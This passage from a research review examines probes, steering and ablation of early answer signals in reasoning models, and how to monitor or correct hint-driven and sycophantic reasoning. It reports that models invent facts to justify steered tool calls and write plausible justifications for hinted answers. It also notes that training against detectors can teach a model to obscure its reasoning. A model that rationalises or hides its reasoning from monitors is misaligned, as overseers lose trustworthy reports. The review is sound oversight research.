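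Cox and colleagues also never added the vector at the last prompt token, where the probe had read the answer. The experiment pushes later activations along a direction found at that token, leaving the early signal unedited. So they claim a causal direction that is relevant to the answer and available before the reasoning, but take no position on whether steering along it edits an early commitment.

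The experiment they propose would stop adding the vector just before the final-answer phrase. This is simple to do because every response to their prompt is supposed to end with "The best answer is:". If the answers still flip, the vector's direct effect on the answer tokens can't be the whole explanation, but if they stop flipping, it probably is.

Even then the steered activations of the reasoning tokens would remain available through attention, so the influence could reach the answer without passing through the words. A fuller version would compare four conditions:

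| Intervention | What a changed answer would show |
|---|---|
| Add the vector only at the last prompt token | The early signal can influence the answer |
| Add it only during the reasoning | The influence comes through the reasoning text or its stored activations |
| Add it only during the answer | The vector can push the answer directly |
| Give the steered reasoning, as plain text, to the unsteered model | The text is enough to change the answer |

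The last condition would distinguish the two kinds of response, because an unsteered model should also reach the wrong answer from a confabulated argument but should reach the right one from an argument that ends in a non-sequitur.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) intervened on the question itself, at the tokens that ask whether an author is in the wrong. It swapped the activations at these tokens between runs with two versions of a prompt, then measured how much of the difference in the model's output the swap reproduced. Swapping at these tokens reproduced about 2.3 to 8.1 times as much of the difference as swapping at the same number of randomly chosen tokens. The method uses activations that the model produced, so it avoids changes many times larger than those that occur naturally.

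*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering tasks* locates a signal even more precisely, in the final tokens of each answer option and the delimiter after it. In three model families, these tokens encode whether the model treats that option as correct. Steering along this direction made the models invent reasoning for the favoured option. These tokens all come before the reasoning, so intervening only on them would avoid the problem with the answer tokens. The effect was weaker on questions that need step-by-step mathematics, in line with the low AUCs on Logical Deduction.

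### Why steering failed on GPT-OSS 20B

Steering had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B. Weaker probes could explain this for three of the four tasks, but not for Anachronisms, where the probe predicted the answer well.

Cox and colleagues speculate that a reasoning model's answer depends less on the early signal than on the text it writes. If they are right, the early answer that probes can decode from GPT-OSS 20B on Anachronisms has little influence on its final answer.

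The method could also be at fault, as they acknowledge. Random steering had little effect on GPT-OSS 20B either, so the steering may have been too small relative to the model's activations. The architecture may also matter. GPT-OSS 20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components, and Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought it needed a different technique. The problem may extend beyond this model. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version distilled from R1, among other pairs, on reasoning errors such as base-rate neglect, and found that steering of a fixed size transferred poorly to a distilled reasoning model.

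A null result is consistent with each of these explanations, so a positive control would help. If some other direction, such as one for the language of the response, easily steers GPT-OSS 20B at the same layer and strength, then the method works and the early answer is weak.

### Steering tool calls in reasoning models

Reasoning models can also be steered on other decisions, such as whether to call a tool. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged activations at the last token before the reasoning, and computed the difference between cases where the model went on to call a tool and cases where it responded without one. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using 100 new examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction. They report that steering changed 7 to 79% of decisions, depending on the setup. The table shows the rates at the highest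 strength for models that reasoned before deciding. The BFCL benchmark combines requests that a tool can fulfil with requests that match no tool.

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Their control was a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task with activations of similar size, a stricter control than Cox and colleagues had. It changed no decisions, while the tool-call direction changed as many as 79%. They describe adding the control during generation, whereas they also applied the tool-call direction while the model processed the prompt, so the two conditions may not match perfectly. But the difference is large, and it suggests that the tool-call direction has a specific effect.

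The result is less impressive given how strong the steering had to be. At α = 4, four times the natural difference between the two kinds of response, steering changed only 6 to 16% of Qwen's decisions. The highest rates required α = 12, or α = 30 for GLM on BFCL, where the activations were much larger. A change of natural size might therefore affect few decisions.

The vector was again active while the model made its decision, so this study has the same main weakness as the earlier one. However, the strongest steering changed 18 to 29% of Qwen's decisions with reasoning switched off and 26 to 62% with it on. If steering affected only the decision directly, it should work about as well without reasoning, so the extra changes probably came through the reasoning, where the vector had many more tokens to act on.

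Steering also tended to lengthen the reasoning. When subtracting the vector stopped Qwen from calling a tool on When2Call, its reasoning grew from an average of 537 tokens to 741. When Qwen called the tool anyway, its reasoning more than doubled, from 208 tokens to 477. When steering towards a tool call failed, the length hardly changed.

Even before steering, the models had reasoned longer on the decisions that steering flipped than on those that held. This was true in all eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction, though in one the difference was tiny. Steering apparently succeeds mostly where the model was already deliberating more and was presumably less sure.

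GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the steered reasoning with the original. Among the 161 induced tool calls on which they agreed, they found invented facts or intentions in 108 and a dismissed constraint in 48. For example, when asked to play "Baby Shark" without steering, Qwen declined because its only tool changed the volume. After steering, it treated the volume tool as the function for playing the song and called it with the volume set to 100.

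By contrast, only four of 88 suppressed calls involved invented support, and most of the others showed hesitation or wavering. When asked for a salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether the city name needed a state, then requested more information. The rate of invention depends on which decision the steering pushes the model towards, because there is always a reason to ask for details, whereas calling an unsuitable tool requires some excuse. The judges also knew which response was steered and in which direction, and this may have made them quicker to see rationalisation.

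### Removing the answer's direction

Steering shows that adding a signal can change the answer. Whether the model relies on the signal in normal use is a separate question, and the natural test is to take the signal away. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li and colleagues tried this with direction ablation. They took the direction d that raises the score of the correct answer's token, scaled to length 1, and subtracted the activation's component along it:

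new h = h − α(h · d)d

The component along d becomes (1 − α) times its original value, so α = 1 removes the signal. Li and colleagues also used α = 3, 5 and 10. The component becomes −2 times its original value at α = 3 and −9 times at α = 10. These settings push the model hard away from the correct word, which makes them closer to steering than to removal. The researchers reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most, and they acknowledge that this may overstate the effect.

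The largest effect occurred in the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. On the ProsQA planning task, ablation at layer 55 of 64 changed whether the answer was correct in 11 of 20 examples (55%, with a 95% interval of roughly 34 to 74%). This was the highest of 48 combinations of model, task and layer, which averaged about 13%. On the graduate-level science questions, the effect never exceeded 10%.

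The paper's examples from this layer show why the 55% is hard to interpret. ProsQA uses made-up words such as "wumpus". Under ablation at α = 5, one response started sensibly and then kept repeating "umpus". Another, at α = 10, contained only fragments of the word. In a third, the sentences stayed intact but "impus" came out as "impu". The unablated model solved over 98% of these problems, so almost any damage would count as a change in correctness. A model that can no longer write a word can't give it as an answer, regardless of when, or whether, it settled on that answer.

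Li and colleagues don't describe a matching ablation of random directions, which would show how much of the effect is general damage. It would also help to count the answers that changed from wrong to right separately from those that changed from right to wrong, as *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) does when it steers models on arithmetic puzzles. One of Li and colleagues' examples from a 7-billion-parameter model did change from wrong to right, which is harder to attribute to damage, but a single case is weak evidence.

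### What each result supports

| Result | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|
| The probe predicts the answer, but steering has no effect | The answer is decodable. The model may not use the signal, or the push may have been too weak or in the wrong place. |
| The probe's direction and random directions change equally many answers | The pushes disrupt the model. |
| The probe's direction changes more answers, with the vector active throughout the response | The direction can influence the answer at some point during generation. |
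| The same happens with the vector added only before the reasoning | The early signal can influence the final answer. |
| Removing the signal at α = 1 changes answers, and removing random directions doesn't | The model normally relies on the signal. |

GPT-OSS 20B on Anachronisms belongs in the first row. The instruction-tuned models of Cox and colleagues belong in the third. The tool calls also belong there, and the comparison with an unrelated direction strengthens the evidence for them. The ablation results don't belong in the last row, because the strengths used exceeded what removal requires and there was no random comparison.

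Even a result in the last row would not establish a committed answer, because an early signal can influence the answer while later reasoning can still change it. To show commitment, researchers would have to add the vector only at the end of the prompt, then let the model continue many times without further steering. If nearly all the continuations ended in the new answer, and answers forced partway through the reasoning agreed with it, the intervention would have moved the point at which the answer was settled, rather than only making the new answer more likely.

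## Acting on an early detection or auditing the finished reasoning

When a probe gives a high score, the operator can act before the model writes anything, interrupt it partway, or let it finish and check the result. Waiting uses more time and tokens but provides more evidence.

The right response also depends on what the probe detects. If the model has settled on a fact it can recall, it may as well answer at once, but when a hint has pushed it towards an answer, skipping the remaining reasoning only produces the hinted answer sooner.

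### The options at each point

| When | Action | Cost | Delay | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before writing | Remove the suspected influence and ask again | An edited prompt, perhaps a second response | Little or one extra response | Activations after the prompt |
| Before writing | Send to closer review | The reviewer's time | Seconds for a model, hours for a person | Activations, then the reviewer's findings |
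| Before writing | Answer directly | None, and it saves the reasoning | Shorter than usual | Activations only |
| Before writing | Steer | Little computation, some risk of damage | Almost none | Activations only |
| During writing | Stop early | Regular probe readings, but fewer tokens | Shorter than usual | Activations and the text so far |
| Afterwards | Audit the text | A second model or a person reads it all | Full response plus the audit | Prompt, reasoning and answer |
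| Afterwards | Probe the final state | Little computation | Full response | Activations from the whole response |
| Afterwards | Withhold the answer | The user gets no answer, or a later one | Until a replacement is ready | The audit or probe that raised the alarm |

Researchers can easily remove the influence in an experiment because they put the hint there. In ordinary use, a probe's score doesn't show which part of the prompt to remove, and the influence may be spread over a long conversation. If the operator finds the influence, they can cancel the original run and rerun the prompt without it, so the model writes only one full response. Letting both versions finish requires a second response, but a difference between the answers is some evidence that the influence mattered.

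Removing a hint can also make the answer worse. In one example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly answered E to an algebra problem without a hint. When given a hint to the correct answer, B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B without mentioning the hint. An operator who removed the hint would have gotten the wrong answer.

Answering directly leaves the hint in place, so it mainly saves tokens. Its effect on accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues studied analytical and commonsense problems, on which written reasoning often helps little or even lowers accuracy. They found that instruction-tuned and reasoning models often used written reasoning post hoc, while models distilled from reasoning models relied on it heavily. Answering directly could therefore greatly reduce the distilled models' accuracy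 while barely affecting that of the others.

Probes also require access to the model's activations. An outside auditor of a closed model doesn't have this access and can read the written reasoning only if the developer provides it.

### Reasons to act early

*Catching rationalization in the act* proposes using the pre-generation probe as a "lightweight gate" before the model generates its reasoning. Responses in those experiments could run to 2,048 tokens. If the model would have used them to defend a hinted answer, the gate avoids both generating that reasoning and having a monitor read it.

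A probe that runs before the reasoning also isn't exposed to a persuasive argument, although the prompt can still cause it to make errors. An auditor has to judge an argument that may be fluent and almost entirely true, like the derivation of B above. The GPT-4o-mini judge that Angdembay and colleagues tested performed worst on wrong answers, where a convincing argument does the most harm.

An early detection also comes before the answer has reached anyone. This matters most when users see the text as the model writes it, or when the model acts before it finishes writing, for example by sending an email. If the system holds everything back until an audit is complete, the audit can block the answer just as well, and acting early only shortens the wait.

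### Reasons to wait

Early detection is less accurate. The pre-generation probes in the hint study had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.82, and Mirtaheri and Belkin themselves describe detection after the reasoning as more reliable.

A reviewer who acts on the early score also has no written reasoning to inspect. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitoring only a model's actions and final outputs works far worse than monitoring its reasoning, and that models become easier to monitor as they write more. These results indicate how much a reviewer loses if the model answers directly, but they don't show that a probe would do worse, because they concern text monitors.

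The hint may also have its effect through the reasoning itself. According to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, unfaithful reasoning is often not purely a justification written after the fact. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes several ways a hint could work. It could produce reasoning that the same model would immediately see as flawed without the hint. It could affect only an early step, such as how the model frames the question, or only a late one, such as how it weighs the evidence. Or it could slightly bias many sentences, none of which looks wrong by itself. The researchers distinguish these possibilities by resampling the model's continuation from different points to see which sentences shift the answers. This requires the written reasoning, which doesn't exist if the operator intervened before the model produced it.

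Finally, the reasoning might have corrected the answer, as R1's did with the Python question. An operator who acts on the first reading treats the early answer as final even in such cases.

### When an early answer does no harm

A model that settles early on a correct answer may not need any intervention. If the second planet model recalls that Jupiter has the shortest day and then writes down the rotation periods, a reader can still check the figures. Cox and colleagues similarly say that reasoning after the fact may be useful when the early belief is correct, but that a false early belief leads to invented premises and conclusions that don't follow.

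An early answer can be better than the one the reasoning produces, as it was for some of the Olmo model's sums. Scalena and colleagues suggest that the text written after the model commits to an answer could help it adjust its confidence or handle follow-up questions.

Early commitment is harmless when the answer is right, but the operator usually doesn't know whether it is, and a reader may mistake the justification for an independent check. If 95 of 100 early answers are correct, the model will still write a sober justification for the other five, and the reader can't easily tell which five they are.

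Early commitment alone is therefore a poor reason to withhold an answer. A better reason is evidence that an irrelevant factor determined the answer, though the answer could still be correct.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A model receives 10,000 prompts that contain a hint, and 1,000 of them would lead to motivated responses. A pre-generation probe catches 60% of these and raises a false alarm on 20% of the rest. If the probe's scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.78, near the upper end of the range in the hint study.

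The probe flags 600 of the 1,000 motivated prompts and 1,800 of the other 9,000, so only a quarter of its 2,400 flags are correct.

Suppose the operator lets the model finish and then audits the flagged responses. The audit catches 80% of the motivated responses it checks and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. If its errors are independent of the probe's, it confirms 480 of the 600 correct flags and 180 of the 1,800 false ones.

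| Procedure | Responses audited | Motivated responses found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe only | 0 | 600 | 1,800 | 25% |
| Probe, then audit the flagged responses | 2,400 | 480 | 180 | 73% |
| Audit 2,400 responses chosen at random | 2,400 | 192 | 216 | 47% |
| Audit everything | 10,000 | 800 | 900 | 47% |

The two-stage procedure finds 60% as many motivated responses as auditing everything, with 24% of the audits and a fifth of the false alarms. It finds two and a half times as many as the same number of random audits would. But it misses 520 of the 1,000, including 400 that the probe doesn't flag. An operator who can't accept that many misses has to audit everything or lower the probe's threshold. With the same bell curves, catching 90% of the motivated prompts would mean also flagging about 57% of the other prompts, for a total of roughly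 6,100.

This procedure saves audits but no generated tokens, because the auditor needs the finished text. To save tokens, the operator has to act on the 2,400 flags directly. But three-quarters of those flags would be false alarms, on prompts where the hint may have been useful or the reasoning may have been needed.

The result also depends on how common motivated responses are. If 1% of prompts produce them instead of 10%, the probe flags 60 motivated responses and 1,980 others, so only 3% of its flags are correct. After the audit, 48 of the 246 remaining flags are correct, or 20%.

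The assumed audit is probably more accurate than a real one would be. Its error rates correspond to an AUC of about 0.93, whereas GPT-5-nano did only about as well as the pre-generation probe at separating motivated from aligned responses. If an audit with the probe's error rates read every response, it would raise 2,400 alarms and find 600 motivated responses, the same number the probe finds before any reasoning is written. If it read only the responses the probe flagged, it would confirm 360 of the 600 correct flags and 360 of the 1,800 false ones, so half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

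### When the detectors make the same mistakes

The two-stage figures are based on the assumption that the probe's false alarms are independent of the audit's. In practice, the same thing may cause both. For example, a hard question may cause the probe to wrongly predict hint-following and also lead the model to write hesitant text that looks suspicious to an auditor.

The next table changes only how often the detectors agree, keeping each one's overall error rates fixed. In the middle case, the audit confirms 90% of the probe's correct flags and repeats 25% of its false alarms.

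| Agreement between probe and audit | Motivated responses found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 480 | 180 | 73% |
| Moderate agreement | 540 | 450 | 55% |
| As much agreement as possible | 600 | 900 | 40% |

When the audit agrees with the probe more often, it rejects fewer of the probe's correct flags but also fewer of its false alarms. In the last row, the audit keeps every correct flag and half of the 1,800 false alarms.

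Agreement between the detectors also reduces what a second one can add. If the operator audits everything and acts on an alarm from either detector, the two together find 920 of the 1,000 motivated responses when their errors are independent, compared with 800 for the audit alone. When the detectors agree as much as possible, they find the same 800 as the audit, so the probe adds only false alarms.

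The best evidence on real detectors is encouraging but narrow. On 144 wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Angdembay and colleagues found almost no correlation between their text judge's scores and their probe's (rank correlation 0.05). Combining the two modestly improved on the judge alone. The probe read completed responses, so the result may not apply to a pre-generation probe. A pre-generation and a post-generation probe on the same model might share more mistakes than the judge and probe did, because both read that model's activations.

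### Results from stopping early

Researchers have tested early stopping more thoroughly than other responses to an early signal. They use it to save tokens, so they judge it by how much accuracy the model keeps.

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as their attention probe's confidence in one option reached a threshold, and took that option as the answer. This works only if the probe is calibrated, meaning that predictions it makes with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. R1's probes were nearly calibrated on MMLU and GPQA-Diamond.

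A threshold of 95% on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and a threshold of 80% on GPQA-Diamond saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that gets 90 of 100 questions right with its full reasoning would get about 87 right.

The paper's abstract reports different savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, "with similar accuracy". It doesn't give the thresholds, and the rest of the paper doesn't explain how these figures relate to the 68% and 50% in the main text. The two pairs could come from different thresholds, since a lower threshold saves more tokens. But 30% can't be the most that the method saves on GPQA-Diamond if the main text reports 50%. The main-text figures are more useful because the paper gives the threshold and the loss of accuracy for each.

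The probe for GPT-OSS 120B also allowed large savings on MMLU with little loss of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it was overconfident and saved less for each point of accuracy lost, possibly because it was trained only on MMLU questions. An operator can't assume that a threshold set on easy questions will work the same way on hard ones.

Scalena and colleagues stop the model and force an answer once their probe has predicted "final-guess" for several sentences in a row. Requiring more sentences makes a premature exit less likely but saves fewer tokens. On MATH-500, the model was right 80% of the time with its full reasoning. Stopping at the first "final-guess" saved 39% of the tokens on average and lowered accuracy to about 71% (89% of the original). Waiting for five in a row saved 26% and lowered accuracy to about 78% (98% of the original). Cutting every response at a fixed fraction of its length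 gave lower accuracy at each level of savings, falling as low as 57%.

The same probe gave uneven results on other tests. It saved 35% of tokens on GPQA-Diamond and 25% on AIME 2025, with small losses of accuracy. On the ZebraLogic puzzles, it saved only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

The abstract's "up to 55%" is the highest median saving for any combination of model and test. Gemma reached it on MATH-500, where its probe fired before the commitment boundary in 16% of responses and never fired in another 25%. Qwen3-14B also reached it on one of the other tests. The figure in the paper's conclusion is "up to 35%", which matches the median for GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500. The 55% figure is therefore a poor guide to what a given model would save.

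Scalena and colleagues warn that even a few premature exits may be unacceptable in medical, legal or safety-critical work. On one test, Qwen3-14B's probe fired too early in 21% of responses.

Stopping early is also limited because it can only remove the end of the reasoning. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that steps with a real effect on the answer are often interleaved with steps that have very little. Much of the unnecessary text may therefore come before the last useful step, where a stopping rule can't remove it without removing that step too.

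Neither early-exit study added hints to its questions. If a hint determines the answer at the start, a probe that stops the model at high confidence could cut the reasoning short, producing the hinted answer and leaving an auditor little text to check. A developer who wants to save compute and still audit the reasoning would first have to test the stopping rule on prompts with hints.

### Remedies for hint-driven answers

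In *MONICA*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine a probe with steering while the model writes. They target sycophancy, which here means following a wrong answer suggested in the prompt. The signal was hard to find in the average over a whole response, so they had GPT-4o extract short passages that did or didn't show sycophancy. From these passages they built 2,000 examples of each kind and trained logistic regressions on the activations.

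During generation, MONICA works as follows:

1. After every few sentences, average the activations of the most recent tokens.
2. Use the probes to turn this average into a score from 0 to 1 at each of several layers.
3. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, set a new steering strength for the text that follows:

   strength = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × average score

4. Steer the model away from the sycophantic direction, which is the difference between the average activations of the two kinds of example.

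For instance, if the minimum strength is 1 and the maximum is 5, an average score of 0.75 gives a strength of 4. Varying the strength is meant to leave the model mostly undisturbed when it isn't deferring to the user.

Hu and colleagues tested three reasoning models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, GPQA and AIME questions with four types of cue. They compared MONICA with a majority vote over five responses, self-reflection, fine-tuning and a fixed form of steering. MONICA was among the best two methods on 33 of 48 measures. It gave the most correct answers in six of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and it didn't require generating five responses per question, as the majority vote does.

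The detailed results are less clear evidence that MONICA reduces sycophancy. With metadata cues on AIME, models using MONICA were right 43% of the time, compared with at most 33% for the other methods. But they also chose the suggested wrong answer 12.7% of the time, slightly more often than with any other method (8.3 to 12.6%). User suggestions produced the same pattern. Since correct answers and suggested answers both became more common, other wrong or missing answers must have become rarer, so much of the gain on these problems didn't come from models deferring less. On MMLU with a cue in a validation function, MONICA did have the lowest rate of suggested answers, at 16%.

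The improvement over no remedy was also modest where the paper reports it. For the Llama model distilled from R1, accuracy on MMLU rose by 0.7 to 6 percentage points, depending on the cue. The accuracy of the answers stated within the reasoning changed by at most two points, and it fell slightly with one cue.

MONICA learned partly from passages that a text monitor could also catch, such as a model writing that it will go with C because the user says C. Its results therefore don't show how well the method handles influence that the model doesn't mention. Mirtaheri and Belkin removed such open admissions from most of their data. Steering could also suppress the admission but leave the influence in place, which would make a later audit harder.

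Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026), in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*, instead steer the model towards faithful reasoning, so that there is something for a monitor to detect. They found directions for faithfulness in the middle and late layers and reported "monitorability recovery rates up to 46%" with side effects below 5%. Steering vectors derived from text the model hadn't written worked about as well as those from its own responses, which makes training data easier to obtain.

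The 46% is a best case, and even then more than half of the problem remains. The approach suits a two-stage procedure because more open reasoning would improve the audit that follows. It doesn't make the answer correct, so someone still has to read the reasoning and act on it.

Steering in response to a false alarm can make a model invent supporting reasoning. In the worked example, an operator who steered on every early flag would steer three unaffected prompts for each motivated one. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less informative. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites evidence that training on outputs alone can teach a model to obscure its written reasoning.

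Neither of these remedies acts on a pre-generation flag for motivated reasoning. MONICA acts only after the model has written some text, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave interventions based on their probes to future work. They say a test of such an intervention should check whether it reduces motivated reasoning without making the model worse on other examples.

A trial could randomly assign flagged prompts to one of three treatments: the usual response, a response with the hint removed, or a response followed by an audit. Some of the hints would need to be correct, because a trial with only wrong hints would overstate the benefit of removing them. The researchers would compare accuracy, tokens used and the number of hint-driven answers that reach the user. They should also assign a random sample of unflagged prompts to the same treatments, to find out whether the treatments help more on the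 prompts the probe flags.
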